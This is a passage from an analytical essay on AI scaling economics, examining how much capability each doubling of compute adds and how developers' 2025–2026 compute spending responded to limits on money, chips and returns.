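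The essay also lets us compare what Anthropic would do alone with what it would accept under a common rule. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), which cites Reuters. Anthropic is therefore willing to wait four to six times as long if its rivals have to wait too. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate as a safety measure. But the difference between the two periods is better evidence of competitive pressure than a general complaint about rivals, because the same person is applying the same rule to the same danger. Some of the difference may reflect caution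 about a first experiment, since The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said the wait could grow over time.

None of these measures limits how much compute a developer buys. Anthropic can postpone a training run and use the chips to serve customers, while its contracts for future capacity remain in force. On September 29, Nvidia and five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI. Developers have shown some willingness to improve their models more slowly if everyone does, but they haven't offered to stop multiplying their compute under the same condition.

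## Whether each doubling of compute really adds the same capability

All four explanations treat each doubling of compute as adding the same amount of capability. Whether it does depends on how capability is measured. On some measures each doubling adds less than the one before, and on others it adds more. Training methods also improved while compute was growing, so compute did not produce all of the progress.

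### Prediction error

The longest record is for loss, a model's error in predicting text. In the scaling laws that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, loss falls as a small power of compute:

loss = *k*/*C*^0.05.

Each doubling of compute multiplies loss by 0.966. Halving the loss takes 20 doublings, or about a million times the compute. In OpenAI's chart, loss falls from 6 to 3 over roughly that range. Because each doubling removes the same percentage of a smaller loss, the reduction shrinks from 0.20 for the first of the 20 doublings to 0.11 for the last.

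Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines how much compute a given improvement requires. If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by loss, as Ord does, the 2020 law requires compute to grow as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a power of what they want to achieve, and intractable if they grow exponentially. Logarithmic returns would require compute to grow exponentially, so the 2020 law is technically better than logarithmic. But the powers that arise in practice are rarely higher than 3, and Ord considers a power of 20 extremely poor. Ord thinks the scaling laws impressed developers because they were smooth and predictable and because there was still a lot of room to spend more.

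The gain from each doubling of compute can shrink, grow or stay the same, depending on how it is measured. Loss falls by slightly less with each doubling. Ord's accuracy rises by slightly more, because each doubling increases it by 3.5% of its current value. The gains are exactly equal only when measured by the logarithm of loss.

Later measurements fit a less favorable curve. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives its usual form as

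loss = *E* + *K*/*C*^κ,

where *E* is a floor. The *Meek Models* curve has this form, with a floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.155. A model with a loss of 2.7 can never halve it, because 1.35 is below the floor. It can halve the excess above the floor, which takes about 6.5 doublings, or 90 times the compute. This price is very sensitive to the exponent. At 0.063, the value Lu uses as an illustration, halving the excess would take about 60,000 times the compute.

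Loss is also hard to relate to anything a user would notice. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each jump is about six doublings, and although the changes in loss were modest, people could easily tell the difference. For most purposes, what matters is which tasks a model can do.

### Test scores

Researchers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A typical score follows an S-shaped curve with repeated doublings of compute. It stays near zero while the questions are too hard, climbs, then levels off as it approaches 100%.

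Fogelson and colleagues offer an explanation for the last part of the curve. Suppose an answer is *T* tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability *e*^(−*L*), where *L* is its excess loss. The chance that the whole answer is right is

*e*^(−*LT*).

When mistakes are rare, the error rate is close to *L* × *T*, so halving it means halving the excess loss, which takes about 90 times the compute. A model that scores 90% needs about 90 times as much compute to reach 95%, and another 90 times to reach 97.5%. Going from 90% to 99% would take about 3 million times the compute. Each doubling therefore adds fewer percentage points than the last, even though it cuts the error rate by the same proportion.

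In *Scaling AI*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2023) estimates what such gains cost. The estimates are based on OpenAI's results on a set of programming problems, with compute converted into dollars by assuming that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train. The last two rows of the table are extrapolations.

| Training budget | Problems solved | Gain per doubling | Cost of each extra point |
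|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% | – | – |
| $100 million | 74% | 3.0 points | $9 million |
| $1 billion | about 80% | 1.8 points | $150 million |
| $1 trillion | about 91% | 1.1 points | $91 billion |

By the time Lohn wrote the report, a system built around GPT-4 had scored 94.4% on this test, higher than the score projected for a trillion-dollar model. Finding a better way to use an existing model had cost far less than training a bigger one.

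Lohn also thought that diminishing returns were starting to slow the growth of training compute. That was wrong, or at least premature, since compute kept growing about fivefold a year. If developers had cared mainly about this score, they would have had good reason to stop, so they must have expected something else from the extra compute. Lohn allowed for this possibility, noting that a small improvement might unlock a valuable ability.

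### One scale for many tests

A single benchmark covers too narrow a range of difficulty to show whether progress is steady over many doublings. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single scale, giving each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the expected score rises along an S-curve as capability exceeds difficulty. A model that does very well on easy tests can therefore be compared with one that has taken only hard tests. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

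On this scale, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. To isolate the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, each trained with a single recipe. Capability rose by about 0.12 units per doubling on average, with estimates for the three generations ranging from 0.08 to 0.14.

This is the most direct support for a constant gain per doubling, but the scale partly explains the result. Ho and colleagues didn't use compute to fit the scale, but they chose an S-shaped formula partly because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. Stretching the top of the scale would keep the models in the same order but make the gains per doubling unequal. A single number also doesn't show differences between skills. For example, several of Anthropic's Claude models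 did better on coding than the formula predicted and worse on a test that uses images.

### From reliable steps to long tasks

A small improvement in each step can make a big difference to how long a task a model can finish. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work this out for a model that gets each step right with probability *p* and fails the task if it makes any mistake. It completes *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. To succeed at a rate *s*, it can therefore attempt at most about

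*n* = ln *s*/ln *p*

steps.

| Reliability per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

When a model's accuracy on each step rises from 99% to 99.5%, its score on a test of single steps rises by only half a point, but the length of task it can finish roughly doubles. The same happens each time the error rate halves, so task length can keep growing long after scores on short tests have nearly stopped improving.

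Sinha and colleagues also tested real models on a simple task. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked the model to keep a running total. The models didn't have to plan anything or recall any facts. Nearly all of them got the first step right, but even the best one, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns, and the benefit of size didn't seem to shrink as models grew, though no family had more than four sizes to compare.

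The results also show where the formula is too simple. The models became less reliable as the task went on, partly because earlier mistakes in their context made further mistakes more likely. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but training them to reason before answering did. In a version with many steps in one turn, GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, 432. Under the formula, these lengths correspond to 99.97% and 99.84% reliability per step, a difference that would barely show up in a test of single steps.

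The best-known measure of AI capability on realistic work is METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long people take to do it, that an AI agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) checked how much of this depends on compute by comparing different sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, every doubling of training compute multiplied the time horizon by roughly the same factor, across about four orders of magnitude, or 13 doublings.

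The gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. Meta had trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, which is an inefficient way to use more compute, and the fit improved when Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this. They still don't consider the evidence decisive, because it comes from only two model families and they estimated many of the time horizons from benchmark scores.

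On the scale that joins the benchmarks, Ho and colleagues found that each unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by about 40. A doubling of compute adds 0.12 units, so the horizon grows by about 54%. An agent that could handle a one-hour task would reach 92 minutes after one doubling, 142 after two and 218 after three. Each doubling adds more time than the last, first 32 minutes, then 50, then 76. With the lowest and highest estimates from the Llama models, the growth would be 36% or 67% per doubling.

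These figures are much higher than the simple account of errors would suggest. If halving the error rate took 6.5 doublings of compute and only doubled task length, each doubling of compute would add about 11% to task length. The formula explains why length can grow by a constant percentage, but not how fast it grows. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, and errors on whole steps of a task may fall faster than errors on single tokens.

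### What better algorithms contribute

Dividing a year's progress by the number of times compute doubled that year seems like an obvious way to find the gain per doubling. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Training compute doubled about 2.3 times a year, so the gain would be 0.24 units per doubling, twice what they found within the Llama generations.

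The lower figure is the better estimate of the effect of compute. Models within a Llama generation differ in compute but share their training methods, while the best models of two successive years differ in both. At 0.12 units per doubling, compute accounts for less than half of the yearly gain. Ho and colleagues attribute the rest, about 0.30 units a year, to better algorithms and data. Their central estimate is that these improvements cut the compute needed to reach the same capability to a sixth each year, but estimates from the three Llama generations range from no reduction to a cut to a fiftieth.

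The same correction applies to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of this measure. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If an algorithm that halves the compute needed is worth as much as a doubling of compute, the gain per doubling depends on how fast algorithms improve.

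| Algorithmic improvement per year | Combined doublings per year | Index points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| 3× | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 6× | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| 10× | 5.6 | 2.5 |

Published estimates of algorithmic improvement cover this whole range. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites 3× a year for pretraining alone and up to 10× for all stages of training combined. Ignoring algorithmic improvement would therefore overstate the effect of compute by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4.

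*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a gain of about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of *e*, or 4.5 points per doubling. If compute grew fivefold a year, it alone would add 10.5 points a year, leaving only 3.5 points of the 14-point total for algorithms. The 10.5 points also exceed the 6 points a year that Epoch AI gives for models that don't use reasoning. A gain of 4.5 points per doubling is probably too high for those models, unless their compute grew much more slowly than compute at the frontier.

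If each doubling of compute added the same gain, progress could rise from 6 to 14 points a year only if compute doubled more than twice as fast. Nothing in the public record suggests that training compute sped up that much in late 2024. Reasoning models gained more from their compute and also used more of it to answer each question. Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024, though their method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated cases that had none. Each doubling may add about the same capability while methods stay the same, and more after they change.

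Separating compute from algorithms is also harder than it looks from the table, because developers use compute to find better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing compute budgets, rather than the passage of time, may explain most measured algorithmic progress, because some methods only show their full benefit in large models. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute for experiments, so in their model, halving the growth of compute would also halve the growth of the time horizon. That assumption leaves out the contributions of researchers and of AI that does their work.

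The gain from doubling compute depends on how the developer uses it. A larger training run with existing methods gains 0.12 units per doubling. A developer that doubles all its research compute also runs more experiments, so some of the 0.30 units a year from better algorithms is part of the return on that spending.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Most of the evidence comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes successful behavior more likely. They have also let models reason for longer before answering. Both methods add capability, but the public evidence on them covers only a short period.

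*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-curve, rather than a power law, to the share of problems a model solves. In the form

score = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀)/(1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*),

*R*₀ is the starting score, *A* is the ceiling, *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* is how steeply the score climbs. With a starting score of 0, a ceiling of 100% and *B* equal to 1, the score changes as follows.

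| Compute relative to *C*ₘ | Score | Gain from the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 33% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 17 points |
| 2 | 67% | 17 points |
| 4 | 80% | 13 points |
| 8 | 89% | 9 points |
| 16 | 94% | 5 points |

A developer that saw only the first two doublings would conclude that returns were logarithmic. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difficulty with a 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained one copy on mathematics problems and another on mathematics and some coding, then fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 training steps. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable. When the researchers continued to 350 steps, which nearly doubled the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, but the mixed run leveled off and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores.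 Accurate predictions over one doubling are therefore weak evidence that the same trend will hold over the next ten.

Gains from reinforcement learning can also be narrow. Cheng and colleagues trained models from two families on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. A doubling of compute that adds several points on a mathematics test may therefore not improve another skill.

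Reinforcement learning also seems to need more compute than longer reasoning to produce the same gain. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares two charts that OpenAI published of scores by o1, its first reasoning model, on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for high school students. With 100 times as much compute for reasoning, the score rose from about 20% to 80%, or 9 points per doubling. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%, or 5 points per doubling. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

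Developers could afford such increases because reinforcement learning initially used very little compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost by about 9%. Once the two use equal amounts, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord concluded in October 2025 that developers were near this point and that cheap gains would soon end.

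Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning is often cheaper but gives the 10,000-fold figure little weight. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, and Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one comparison, scores rose more than twice as fast with one reinforcement learning method as with another. The slowdown Ord expected has not appeared in the capabilities index, which was still rising by 14 points a year in November 2026. That doesn't refute his account of the o1 charts, because better methods and other uses of compute also raise the index.

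Compute for reasoning comes closest to a logarithmic return in the ordinary sense. In a July 2026 note on measures of capability, METR cites results from AlphaCode, an early AI system for programming contests. AlphaCode solved almost no problems with one attempt each, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. Each thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, added roughly 15 percentage points.

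Simple statistics gives a reason to expect each doubling of compute to add about the same gain, or slightly less. If the quality of an AI's attempts follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 attempts is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is 4.9 above it. The second thousandfold increase adds about half as much as the first. Choosing the best attempt also requires a way to recognize it. METR notes that where no automatic check exists, common methods for choosing among answers stop improving after several hundred attempts.

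Unlike training compute, this compute has to be paid for again with every new question, but its cost falls quickly. Epoch AI found that scoring about 27% on a set of very hard mathematics problems took 43 million tokens with one OpenAI model in April 2025 and 5 million with another that December. Tokens from the later model were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold over those eight months.

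### Which measure an actor would care about

The case for a constant gain per doubling is strongest when capability is measured on a roughly logarithmic scale, such as the capabilities index, the number of times the error rate has halved, or the logarithm of task length. The direct evidence covers about 13 doublings within a few families of open models, but not the newest frontier models. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, most scaling laws for reinforcement learning are unpublished.

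The right measure depends on what someone wants done. In Fogelson and colleagues' example of the two software engineers, the one who wants short tasks done correctly would look at the score, and the one who wants longer tasks done would look at task length. A hospital or a bank might pay a great deal for fewer errors because, as METR points out, going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. For that customer, the number of times the error rate has halved is a better guide than the score, and each halving takes about the same number of compute doublings as the last.

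These choices lead to different stopping points from the same training curve. If the score is bounded, an actor that values every point equally eventually has almost nothing left to gain. An actor that values each halving of errors equally has logarithmic returns and should stop at a fixed budget. If an actor values every extra hour of task length equally, the estimate from the Llama models implies that doubling compute raises the value of its capability by about 54%, which is an elasticity of 0.62 in the terms used for commercial value. That actor would still have a stopping point, but a doubling of demand would multiply its best amount of compute by about six.

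## What the spending record shows when money, chips or returns ran short

The four explanations predict the same spending boom as long as money, chips and returns are all sufficient. They differ on what a developer would do if one of the three ran short.

| Explanation | Returns to one use of compute fall | Investors pull back | Chips become scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended appetite | Moves compute to other uses and keeps the total growing | Raises money elsewhere, at almost any cost | Pays more and takes all it can get |
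| Logarithmic limit | Moves compute, but keeps total spending near a fixed sum | Trims its budget slightly | Spends the same sum and gets fewer chips |
| Commercial value | Moves compute to whatever customers pay for | Drops projects that no longer pay | Spends less, unless customers pay more |
| Competition | Moves compute to whatever wins customers for its rivals | Cuts little while its rivals keep spending | Spends the same sum and tries to secure chips first |

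The predictions about scarce chips follow from the earlier formulas. If value grows with the logarithm of compute, the best budget is the same whatever compute costs. In the contest model, only the ratio between rivals' spending matters, so a price rise that affects both leaves their budgets unchanged. If value has an elasticity of 0.68, a 40% rise in the price of compute cuts the best budget by about half, and demand would have to grow by 26% to restore that budget.

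All four explanations predict that a developer will move compute away from a use whose returns have fallen. When this happens, only what happens to total spending helps to distinguish between the explanations.

### OpenAI's smaller training run

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The midpoints of these ranges give a cost of about $480 million. Each full generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue the pattern. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

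In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models that Meta had released within eight months. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, did at least as well as this trend predicted. But Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

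Meanwhile, developers had found a cheaper source of progress in post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, most models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's example, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining a model and $2 million on post-training. Tripling the pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would cost another $4 million.

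OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because post-training a large model takes many experiments and a lot of specially prepared data, and Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding. This is Epoch AI's inference from the circumstances, not OpenAI's own explanation.

Although the final training run shrank, OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The rise is evidence against a fixed budget, and the smaller run against the idea that developers want ever-larger runs for their own sake. Developers may still want as much capability as possible, since that goal would also lead them to spend first where each dollar adds the most. If Epoch AI is right that the company was in a hurry, competition affected how OpenAI used its compute, though not necessarily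 how much it bought.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be brief. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would soon take up much of the training budget, and tripling it would cost almost as much as tripling the whole budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

OpenAI doesn't publish the figures that would settle this. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the pretraining of two Chinese models at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5's, which implies 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5. The informal estimates for the largest runs of 2026 are higher, at about 10²⁷, so they have probably started growing again, whether or not GPT-6 was one of them.

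### How developers divide their compute

GPT-5's smaller run had little effect on the total because final training runs take up only a small part of a developer's compute. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that these runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, 22.6% of MiniMax's and 12.3% of Z.ai's. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models the companies never released. The rough breakdown of compute spending below combines these estimates with Epoch AI's figures for inference. The periods for the Chinese companies don't match exactly, and rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

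| Developer | Final training runs | Other R&D | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 7% | 66% | 26% |
| MiniMax, mostly 2025 | 18% | 61% | 21% |
| Z.ai, late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12% | 84% | 5% |

The OpenAI figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so they include projections for the end of that year. Without Hailuo, MiniMax's video model, the share of the company's R&D compute spending that went to final runs falls from 22.6% to about 12%.

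Skipping the GPT-4.5 run entirely would have saved OpenAI about an eighth of the $4 billion by which its annual R&D compute spending was due to grow. Training compute, the quantity with the longest record, is therefore a poor measure of how much compute a developer wants. Returns to larger final runs could fall sharply while the company still had good uses for more chips.

The large share that goes to experiments also matters for the commercial explanation, because a developer gets only part of the return on its research if followers can learn what works without repeating the experiments. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively more on final runs for this reason. MiniMax fits that expectation, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show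 whether the expectation is right.

### When spending outran cash flow

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so their growth depends on how much the big cloud companies are able and willing to build. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before any investment. Capital spending was growing about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter.

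Ehsan (2026) reports in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* that the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, more than their operating cash flow of $542.9 billion. This had not happened before in data going back to 2011. A year earlier, their free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital spending, was $143.5 billion.

Some companies ran out of free cash flow sooner than their own trends implied. The third-quarter figures below come from Wang (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*.

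| Company | When Epoch AI's trend put free cash flow at zero | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Alphabet's result includes a $5.2 billion European Union fine and the cost of stockpiling chips to sell, but Ehsan notes that its free cash flow was also negative in the second quarter.

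The companies paid for the difference partly at their shareholders' expense. In the first nine months of the year, the five cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion. Alphabet raised about $12.4 billion from share sales and $29 billion from debt, and Microsoft sold dollar bonds for the first time since 2017. When their own cash no longer covered their spending, the companies looked for outside money instead of slowing down. A fixed budget wouldn't explain that choice, but the other three explanations would.

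### How Anthropic borrowed before it had the revenue

According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in data centers in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Investors had arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged.

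Other companies did most of this borrowing. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to a company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Five other companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centers for Anthropic, with similar support from Google.

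The interest rates roughly show what the guarantee is worth. Lenders accepted 5.75% on $24 billion of debt that Broadcom supports but wanted 8.5% on $4.5 billion that it doesn't. On the $24 billion, the difference would be $660 million a year. Part of the difference is due to lenders without Broadcom's support being repaid last.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. That seems right for 2026, but lenders took on Anthropic's risk without Broadcom's support for only 13% of the chip loan. The rest depended on Broadcom, a supplier that earns more when Anthropic expands. Suppliers can also limit their support. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that in August Nvidia reduced its proposed initial guarantee for an OpenAI project in Ohio from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion. The Information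 disagrees with Epoch AI and calls capital, rather than compute, the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and puts the total investment needed by 2030 at close to $7 trillion.

OpenAI's spending plans first shrank and then grew. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that in February the company gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030, presented as a more moderate plan. A July presentation put compute and infrastructure at $856 billion, 43% more, although the two figures may not cover the same things. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI cut its forecast of the cash it would burn by 2030 from $305 billion to $278 billion. Its partners pay for much of the construction, so OpenAI can plan more compute without needing more of its own cash. The lower February target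 is therefore weak evidence of where OpenAI would stop increasing its spending.

### Falling share prices and steady budgets

Investors began to object more forcefully in October 2026. Meta's shares fell 7% on October 22, after it reported negative free cash flow and raised the lower end of its spending plans. The company said it expected to "continue investing aggressively" (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). A week later Alphabet's shares fell 12.6%, their largest one-day drop since the company went public, according to Wang. On October 30, Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in value. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes the fall partly to AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel.

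*Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon signaled that week they would keep spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the companies' spending plans for 2026 as the year went on.

| Planned spending, in billions of dollars | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
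| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |

Microsoft made the only cut, because other companies were late in supplying it with capacity. For 2027, Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly" and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", while Meta put off giving a figure.

These plans are weak evidence of how companies respond to falling share prices, because the companies announced them before most of the falls. The slump that ABC News described in *AI stock slump raises question if investors are taking profits* (2026) provides slightly stronger evidence. Investors were already nervous about AI spending in June, yet the July plans were well above January's.

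Shareholders also have limited power to force a change. Phillips points out that Meta had over $82 billion in cash and securities and was creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control.

Sales growth gives the cloud businesses a good reason to ignore a bad week on the stock market. According to Wang, third-quarter revenue rose 39% from a year earlier at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's and 103% at Google's. Meta has a weaker commercial case for its spending, because it earns its money mainly from advertising and its revenue rose 26% while its capital spending rose 80%. Zuckerberg's fear of being poorly positioned when superintelligence arrives fits Meta's spending better than its current sales do.

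Some forecasters expect investors to limit spending. In December, Bloomberg cut its 2027–2030 capital spending forecast for smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion. China.com's *AI基建烧钱潮踩刹车了吗* (2026) attributes the lower forecast to higher financing costs, limited electricity and stricter project approvals, and stresses that the companies hadn't cut their spending. Bloomberg lowered its forecast for Microsoft by 11% but for Amazon by only 2%.

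### When chips ran short

A large data center takes about two years to build, so spending in any year largely reflects decisions made one or two years earlier. Meta, for example, will not start paying to lease two large sites in Texas and Louisiana until 2028 and 2029. A company's spending could therefore keep rising for some time after it decided to stop expanding.

The delay also keeps supply from responding quickly to a jump in demand. In November 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive said the company was "largely sold out through 2027", according to Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*. Prices for its older chips had risen 30% to 50% in a single quarter. Oracle was using 97.9% of its AI chips and charging 20% more to renew expiring contracts. The head of Vertiv, which makes data center equipment, named electricity, permits and skilled labor as the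 constraints. Politics may become another constraint. After candidates who favored restrictions on data centers won in the November elections, OpenAI discussed revising its expectations for capacity in 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

Anthropic bought compute even at higher prices. In the spring it agreed to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than twice what it spent on all its compute in 2025. If the price covered Colossus 1 alone, it would come to about $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent, compared with a usual rate of about $2. The true premium is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2.

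Anthropic's spending rose faster than its revenue in the third quarter, so it didn't have a fixed budget. A company that wanted compute without limit would have paid the premium, and so would one losing customers because it had too few chips.

xAI's side of the deal is harder to square with an open-ended appetite. It gave up roughly half the compute it had at the end of 2025, at a moment when chips were scarce and expensive. According to Epoch AI, its parent SpaceX has since rebuilt its business around renting out some of its capacity, and Google is a customer too. A developer that valued compute above everything else would have kept the chips. But xAI was also planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice its total at the end of 2025, so it may have sold access to an older site to help pay for a newer one.

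Chinese developers have faced a more lasting shortage, because US export controls restrict their access to advanced chips. Over 12 months, MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. Neither company was limiting its spending to protect profits. Z.ai, for example, spent almost seven times its revenue on R&D compute in the first half of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

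They have also found ways to get more from less compute. A 100-fold shortfall in compute is 6.6 doublings. At the 0.12 units of capability per doubling that Ho and colleagues measured, it would leave a developer about 0.8 units behind the frontier, equal to a year and a half of progress there. Chinese developers are strong in open-weight models, the best of which trail the frontier by only about four months. Borrowed methods, training on other models' answers and better algorithms probably make up much of the difference.

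Chinese developers are short of money as well as chips, so the controls don't show the effect of a chip shortage alone. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Even with unlimited access to chips, the Chinese firms would have had far less to spend.

### How much of the growth was catching up

The leading developers' compute has been growing faster than the supply of AI chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI compute had roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's had quadrupled. Tripling is 1.6 doublings and quadrupling is 2, so about a fifth of OpenAI's growth came from taking a larger share of the total.

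OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep expanding their compute faster than the world total for long. Together they used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. They may have even less time, because Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth in the total slows to that rate, the two companies would need every AI chip in the world after about three and a half years.

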